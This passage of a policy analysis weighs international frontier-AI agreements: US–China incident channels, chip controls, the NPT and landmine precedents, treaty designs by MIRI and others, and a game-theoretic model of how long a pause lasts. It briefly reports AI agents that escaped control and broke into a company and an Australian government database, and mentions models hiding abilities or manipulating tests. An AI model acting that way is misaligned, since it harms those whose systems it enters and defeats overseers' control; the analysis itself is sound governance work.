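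Critics reply that AI incidents will not stay within two countries. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, and Australia has no seat in the dialogue. They also think the United States is giving up influence over bodies that will exist anyway. The vote on the panel supports them, because no NATO ally voted with the United States.

China's position sounds more generous, which makes critics doubt it. Supporting UN bodies that cannot make binding rules requires little of Beijing and appeals to developing countries, many of which want more say and more access to the technology. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. It would compete with the UN for governments' attention, which is hard to reconcile with calling the UN the main channel.

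China has also held back when a text was more specific or covered military uses. It did not sign the ministers' statement on frontier AI in Seoul or endorse the texts from the last two summits on military AI. This supports the cynical reading, but not completely, because the agenda in Yuyuan Tantian, with its deadlines for reporting and consequences for silence, went further than anything the American government has published about the incident channel. It also included giving more countries a voice. However, the agenda was commentary, and the Chinese government has not formally proposed any of it.

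### Chips and the race

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rule covers data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

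A week earlier, a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), had accused the United States of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as a test of the improved relations. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding on human control.

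History partly supports Bessent's view. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms control treaties with it. Export controls need not prevent the United States and China from agreeing to warn each other about accidents. They are a bigger obstacle to agreements to limit AI capabilities, because China could suspect that the limits were another way for the United States to hold it back.

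The exchange of testing methods that Bessent wanted is somewhere in between. Both countries would gain from knowing how to detect a model that hides its abilities. But a shared test for dangerous skills can also reveal what a laboratory's models can do, and perhaps help the other country bring out the same skills in its own models.

When Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argued in November that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. If the lead is the main safety measure, any rule that slows American AI development makes the country less safe, and the only agreements left are those that don't slow it, such as the September agreement.

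### Is this another non-proliferation treaty?

Rivals have made a serious agreement before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired a disarmament committee in Geneva, and on 24 August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of a nuclear non-proliferation treaty to it. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The General Assembly endorsed a revised text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and states began signing it on 1 July.

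During the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, but both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union worried above all about West Germany, and the United States did not want more governments to be able to start a nuclear war. The main obstacle to an agreement was an American plan for a NATO nuclear force that would have included West Germany. By the end of 1966 the United States had given up the plan, and the Soviet Union tolerated the American weapons already in Europe.

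Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty was in effect a bargain between the superpowers to restrain other countries, with each putting pressure on its own side. In the 1970s, for example, the United States made South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, abandon their nuclear weapons programmes.

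There is some basis for a similar bargain on AI. Bessent's list of subjects for the dialogue included agents that escape control and non-state actors who use AI for attacks. Neither government wants a terrorist group to get help with a biological weapon from a chatbot, whichever country made it. The two governments could agree on what developers must test for before release, then press their own companies and partners to comply. In Caixin, Abiri proposed these testing requirements as the next subject for the talks.

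But the comparison with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty fails in several ways. By 1967 the United States had about 31,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union more than 8,000. Each already had more than enough to destroy the other, so they gave up almost nothing by signing a treaty that left their arsenals alone. The United States and China are still competing over who will have the strongest AI, and each sees the other's progress as the main danger. The 1968 treaty was meant to restrain third countries, whereas the country Washington most wants to restrain today is China itself, which is the purpose of its chip controls.

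AI is also harder to control than nuclear material. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce and which inspectors can weigh. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, and counting them might serve a similar purpose, but anyone can copy a trained model once a company has published it. Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models, which wins them customers and reputation. Beijing would have to give up this commercial advantage to stop the models from spreading. Moscow gave up no such advantage by opposing the spread of nuclear weapons, because it did not sell them.

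The non-proliferation treaty also promised states without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology and disarmament negotiations by the nuclear powers, and those states insisted on regular reviews of the treaty. Many of them still think the nuclear powers have broken the disarmament promise. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992. A deal in which two countries kept the most capable AI and told the rest to do without it would meet the same resentment from the start, and the rest now include countries with their own AI industries, such as France, Japan and Canada.

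Those governments are in any case pushing in the opposite direction from the non-proliferation treaty, through which two powers tried to restrain smaller states. Smaller states used the Call for Control and the Paris Call to try to get some control over companies that are mostly American.

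## Which cross-bloc alignments on frontier AI safety are plausible, and would they last?

The texts on frontier AI that governments have signed so far are not binding, so the signatories still have to decide what kind of agreement to pursue next. The landmine ban is a natural model because several signatories helped to write it, but AI differs from landmines in ways that affect which states have to take part and how long they could stay in an agreement.

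### How frontier AI differs from banned weapons

More than 50 countries had produced anti-personnel mines, and almost any one of them could stay out of the ban without undermining it. Companies in two countries build most of the strongest AI models. A limit on frontier AI would therefore need only a few governments, but it would achieve little without the United States.

AI also changes faster than treaties do. The nuclear ban treaty took three and a half years to enter into force after it was adopted. A treaty could cap the computing power used to train a model, but better algorithms would let developers reach the same ability with less, so somebody would have to keep lowering the cap.

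Giving up landmines cost most armies little, but governments that limited AI would expect to lose a great deal of economic growth.

Campaigners also have few victims to point to. The AI agents that escaped in 2026 broke into a company and a government database, but nobody was maimed. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global rules may be politically feasible only after a crisis. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, for example, states took five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and both superpowers signed it.

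The risk of losing control of an AI system makes agreement easier, because such a system would endanger the country that built it. Even rivals therefore have a selfish reason for caution, much as armies did with mines that could kill their own soldiers.

Compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to check than compliance with a mine ban. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that software is intangible and that its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. It compares the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined that treaty and then ran a large secret weapons programme.

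### Five possible coalitions

| Coalition | Nearest precedent | Shock most likely to break it | Plausible by 2030? | Durable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty led by middle powers | Nuclear ban | American pressure on individual members | Yes for testing rules, no for limits on training | Members would probably stay, with little influence on the United States |
| US–Chinese deal on incidents | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | A crisis over Taiwan | Yes, it half exists | Moderately |
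| Chip makers and data-centre hosts | Nuclear Suppliers Group | American retaliation | Not against American wishes | No |
| Safety rules in return for access and expertise | Montreal Protocol | Donors stop paying | Yes, on a small scale | As long as the money lasts |
| Governments, companies and scientists | Paris Call on cyberspace, 2018 | An American order to the companies | Yes, it exists | The forum may last longer than the promises |

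### A treaty led by middle powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can affect how companies deploy models through its market, regional influence or regulation. The most likely founders of a coalition are the states that signed both declarations of 2026 (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway). Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and Spain are nearly as likely. A coalition would give these states a say over a technology they depend on.

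How much a treaty would burden its member countries depends on its terms. If it required independent tests before a company could sell a model in their markets, they might get new models later than other countries. If it banned training above a certain size, most of them would give up nothing, because they do no such training. The nuclear ban has the same weakness, since its members have no nuclear weapons to give up.

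One published design for such a treaty is much more ambitious and aims to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. If a state crossed agreed limits on AI research, members would jointly impose penalties, rising from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence.

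The population threshold is the harder one to meet. On rough current figures, the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control produce about 15 per cent of world output but have only 6 per cent of world population. If the rest of the EU joined, the group would pass 20 per cent of output but still have less than 10 per cent of population. India alone could close that gap. Without India or China, the group would need something like Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together, none of which signed the Call.

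The designers admit that a superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach might accept total isolation. One of them has conceded that the first version does not deal with American pressure on individual members, and suggested heavy penalties for members that defect. That pressure looks like the fatal problem, because the United States has kept every state under its nuclear umbrella out of the nuclear ban treaty, which, unlike this proposal, did not ask them to boycott American companies.

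Forethought, a research group, advises rich democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to do nearly the opposite. It expects American companies to build superintelligence first and thinks the United States could end up producing 99 per cent of world output. It recommends that these countries help the United States beat China while it still needs their help, and use that need as leverage. This is closer to how allies behave in practice, but any American promise would be hard to enforce once the United States had won.

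Countries from different blocs could plausibly agree to a treaty on testing and incident reports, but not to one that punished the United States for training large models. Members of the testing treaty would have little reason to leave it.

### A narrow deal between the United States and China

The two governments already have a channel for incidents, but they have not defined what counts as one. Using the channel would give each government early warning, and the downside is small, mainly the embarrassment of admitting a weakness in one of its own laboratories.

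The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is an encouraging precedent. The American and Soviet navies promised to avoid collisions and dangerous manoeuvres, and their officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement outlasted the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Its rules were specific, and it did not limit how many ships either side could build.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause in certain kinds of development. Examples are AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models manipulating their own tests, and an unusual jump in computing power. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims only to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile.

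Some groundwork for this exists. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. Researchers at CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have taken part in an expert dialogue with Americans that produced reports on AI terminology. These reports are useful because the two governments could not agree even on a name for their own dialogue.

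Others expect very little. The columnist Gideon Rachman wrote in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that "nothing of significance was agreed" at the November summit in Shenzhen.

An incident channel is still the most plausible of the five, and it would probably fall out of use before either side renounced it. The main danger to it is a crisis over Taiwan, since such crises have interrupted military channels before. Wagman's brakes are much less likely because President Trump is reluctant to add guardrails.

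### What a verified limit would require

Several researchers have designed agreements that would go beyond warnings and limit AI training. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a deal that the United States and China would start and other countries would join. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. By 2025, about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had already passed 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed limit.

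Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO members and China sign, and focuses on when they should relax the limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty, which would allow large training runs under strict oversight.

| Design | Main limit | Who checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | No training above 10²⁴ operations; bans on some research | A technical body, with chips in monitored buildings and short-notice inspections | Sanctions, loss of hardware, and in the last resort targeted cyber or military attack |
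| Finke | A cap on training computation, which members raise in steps | Left to other proposals | Mainly damage to reputation |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Oversight above a computing threshold | Auditors of models, security and management | A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development |
| Middle-power design | Limits like MIRI's | The same kind of system as MIRI's | Sanctions up to economic isolation; self-defence |

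MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its full agreement immediately. In its staged plan, the two countries first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. They then open secure channels and tell each other about major training runs before negotiating limits at a later stage. The September channel resembles part of the second stage.

Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make its measures less effective. The longer 2025 draft of the same title adds that its detection methods do not prevent a state from openly breaking the agreement. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might also abandon the agreement and build superintelligence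 themselves.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to work out how long a pause could last before that happened, using a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. When both pause, each worries that the other will secretly carry on. If the follower did, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, because it normally gets 81 per cent of its progress from copying the leader, and copying yields less as the gap closes. The leader would therefore have 12 months to notice and respond.

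Chips keep accumulating during the pause, though, and in the model computing power doubles every six months. After two years of the pause, a secret dash would take only 5.74 months. As the dash gets shorter, the two countries need more monitoring to deter it, and eventually monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In the main example this happens in month 19 of the pause, when the time to respond falls below 6.89 months.

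| Change to the example | Last month in which both gain from the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do verified safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never pays |

The exact numbers of months mean little because Gan assumed the national payoffs and the costs of monitoring. The logic is more useful and implies that an agreement that froze models but let chip stocks grow would weaken every month. The agreement would also be weaker between closer rivals, since a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

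AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, with a five-year pause. By Gan's numbers, a pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring or some limit on chips. Any verified limit before 2030 looks unlikely, although a serious accident could change that quickly.

### Chip makers and data-centre hosts

MIRI's design relies on chips because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Japan, South Korea and Germany supply much of the rest of the supply chain. Together with the Netherlands and Taiwan, they could in theory refuse to sell to any developer that skipped safety tests. States that host large data centres for foreign companies, such as the Emirates, Malaysia and Norway, could refuse to run that developer's models.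 The hosts would make the coalition cross-bloc, since the chip-supplying states are all American partners.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips alongside an international AI agency. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies admit AI services to their markets only if the services meet verifiable safety standards. It also warns that controls on computing power will work only temporarily, because dangerous abilities will need less of it as algorithms improve.

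These states would gain leverage. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, argues that a chokepoint in the supply chain is worth having in almost any future, and Chatham House recommends that middle powers specialise in one segment. But both want middle powers to use that leverage to gain influence or keep their access to AI. A government that threatens to withhold machines unless it gets access to the best models cannot easily make the same threat over safety.

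A coalition of countries that supply chipmaking technology or host data centres would be very risky for its members. ASML's most advanced machines depend on light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate directly against the Netherlands. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for defence, and China would object to Taiwan signing anything as a state. A data-centre host that imposed strict rules could lose the investment to a neighbour.

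The Nuclear Suppliers Group was a cross-bloc coalition of this kind. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and agreed on rules for selling nuclear technology. Both superpowers wanted to restrain third countries. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but had become a useful partner. If the leading power can win an exception to the rules of a group it helped found, a group formed against its wishes would probably not last long.

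A chip coalition that includes the United States is plausible, and the existing export controls against China are a version of it. But those controls exist to keep China behind, which makes them a poor basis for a safety agreement that China might join.

### Safety rules in return for access and expertise

Kenya, South Africa and other developing countries could back safety rules in return for computing power, training and a share in testing. Rich countries in the coalition would gain votes at the UN, incident reports from more places and a better answer to the charge that safety rules protect Western companies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the UN climate convention, under which all states have "common but differentiated responsibilities" and richer ones do more.

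The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a better precedent because it worked. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. China and India still stayed out at first, but both joined within two years of the members' 1990 decision to create a fund to pay for substitutes. The fund had a clear purpose because experts could estimate costs, such as the price of a new refrigerator factory.

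Access to AI is harder to price, and China offers help with AI without asking for safety rules in return. If the rules excluded cheap open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, poorer countries would have to give up a tool they already use. A small bargain is therefore more likely than a grand one, perhaps a few regional testing centres funded by rich countries, and it would last as long as the funding did. Donors can redirect such funding quickly, as they have in mine clearance, where money has shifted to a few countries at war.

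### Governments with companies and scientists

The Paris Call of November 2026 already joins governments, companies and researchers. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, from the Asia Research Institute at the National University of Singapore, argues that middle powers must build safety frameworks, working closely with Silicon Valley, because the two AI superpowers have put national interests first. Governments would get information that only the companies have, companies would get predictable rules, and scientists would get a say in what counts as safe. But the companies would have to publish awkward test results and might lose ground to rivals that had made no such commitments.

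Critics also suspect their motives. Wagman says it is fair to ask whether companies leading a race would benefit from asking everyone to slow down, though she now thinks their concern is harder to dismiss.

The nearest precedent is the similarly named Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which President Macron launched in 2018. Hundreds of companies supported it. The United States joined only in 2021, after a change of president, and Russia and China stayed out. The Call still exists, but states continue to hack one another.

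An alliance with American companies is most likely to break if the American government cuts off foreign access to their models, which has already happened once. In mid-2026 Anthropic announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, as Winter-Levy recounts, the American government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the restriction. American companies can therefore promise foreign governments only what Washington allows. This coalition is still the most likely to produce visible results soon, and its promises would be more reliable if France or Canada wrote them into law.

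### Is a ban without the leading developers empty?

Sceptics say a limit on AI would have no effect if the United States and China rejected it. Others answer that other countries can set norms, withhold what developers need and bring the two powers in later.

The record on norms is mixed. The landmine ban probably made states that did not join more cautious for a time, but the nuclear ban has not changed the arsenals of states that value their weapons highly. Frontier AI is much closer to nuclear weapons than to landmines in how highly states value it. Norms about testing have better prospects because they do not require anyone to give up AI. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has obliged developers who sell the most capable models there to assess and reduce serious risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the accompanying code of practice, but Meta refused.

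Outsiders have more leverage over the supply of AI inputs than the landmine campaign had over the supply of mines. Exporters such as Italy joined the landmine ban, but any country that wanted mines could make its own, whereas no country can yet make the best AI chips alone. However, the states with this leverage depend on the country they would be using it against.

Great powers that stay out of a treaty at first have seldom joined it later. No major military power that initially stayed out of the landmine ban has joined it in 29 years. China and India did join the Montreal Protocol, but the United States and Europe were already in it and offered money. France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty 24 years after it opened for signature, but two superpowers had written it.

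The sceptics are right about limits on training, but outsiders with large markets can still set conditions on what companies sell there.

### The objection from Finland

On 19 October 2026, an army officer said that Finland's armed forces were gathering information from suppliers for a plan to buy a million anti-personnel mines, for which the country has set aside about €100 million. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, reports that Finland wants the mines made in Finland. On 28 October, President Stubb and Norway's prime minister met leaders from 29 countries online to discuss keeping advanced AI under human control.

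Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, sees the same security argument behind Finland's decision to leave the landmine ban and its push for global AI controls. Stubb justified leaving the ban by pointing out that Russia had never joined it. If that is a good reason, any state could leave an AI agreement as soon as an outsider pulled ahead.

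The objection is serious, but Russia's absence from the ban cannot by itself explain Finland's exit, because Russia was already outside it when Finland joined in 2012. The Week's *Why are Finland and other nations leaving the land mine treaty?* quotes Stubb describing the move as part of Europe "taking greater responsibility for our own defense". *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a report by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, identifies several causes, including political shifts in the United States and Finland. It finds that the most important was Finland's changed assessment of Russian strategy and tactics after watching the war in Ukraine.

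Finland tolerated a country outside the treaty for thirteen years, and left when that country looked more dangerous. An AI agreement would be more vulnerable to this, because an outsider's abilities could change in months.

On the other hand, Finland could leave the landmine ban and buy mines, but leaving an AI agreement would not enable it to build a frontier model. The objection therefore matters most for the United States and China. A country like Finland would be tempted to use a model that the agreement forbids, most likely in its armed forces and because Russia was using one.

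A treaty could wait to take effect until the important states had joined. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so no state had to go first alone. But a threshold can give individual states a veto. The treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and thirty years after it opened for signature it is still not in force. A threshold based on a share of the world's AI computing power would not name any states, but if it were high enough to be useful, the United States could still block the treaty by staying out.

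Verification helps against secret cheating by members, which is the main fear between the United States and China. It would not have kept Finland in the landmine ban, since nobody doubted that Russia had mines. Even against cheating, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers only how to detect violations, not enforcement. It assumes that states might spend billions on evading checks.

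The designs differ most on exit. MIRI would require 12 months' notice, during which the technical body could make sure that the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If an outsider started building, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is short for a treaty. In one comparison of 86 agreements, only 28 per cent had shorter notice periods. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

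A long notice period would protect the members that stay, but it might not stop a member from leaving quickly. In Gan's example, a secret dash after a two-year pause takes less than six months. A government that discovered one would not wait another six months for its notice to run out, and would more likely announce a suspension, as Ukraine did with the landmine ban. A short notice period combined with a fixed term would probably work better. Finke proposes a five-year term, after which the members either agree on conditions for relaxing the limits, extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government has less reason to break a commitment that will end soon, although companies could spend the last year preparing to race.

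All of this applies to agreements that leave members weaker than outsiders, as when Finland gave up a weapon that Russia kept. A state that reports its AI accidents, or tests models before its hospitals and power companies use them, gives up much less, and Russia's refusal to do the same would be a weak reason to stop.
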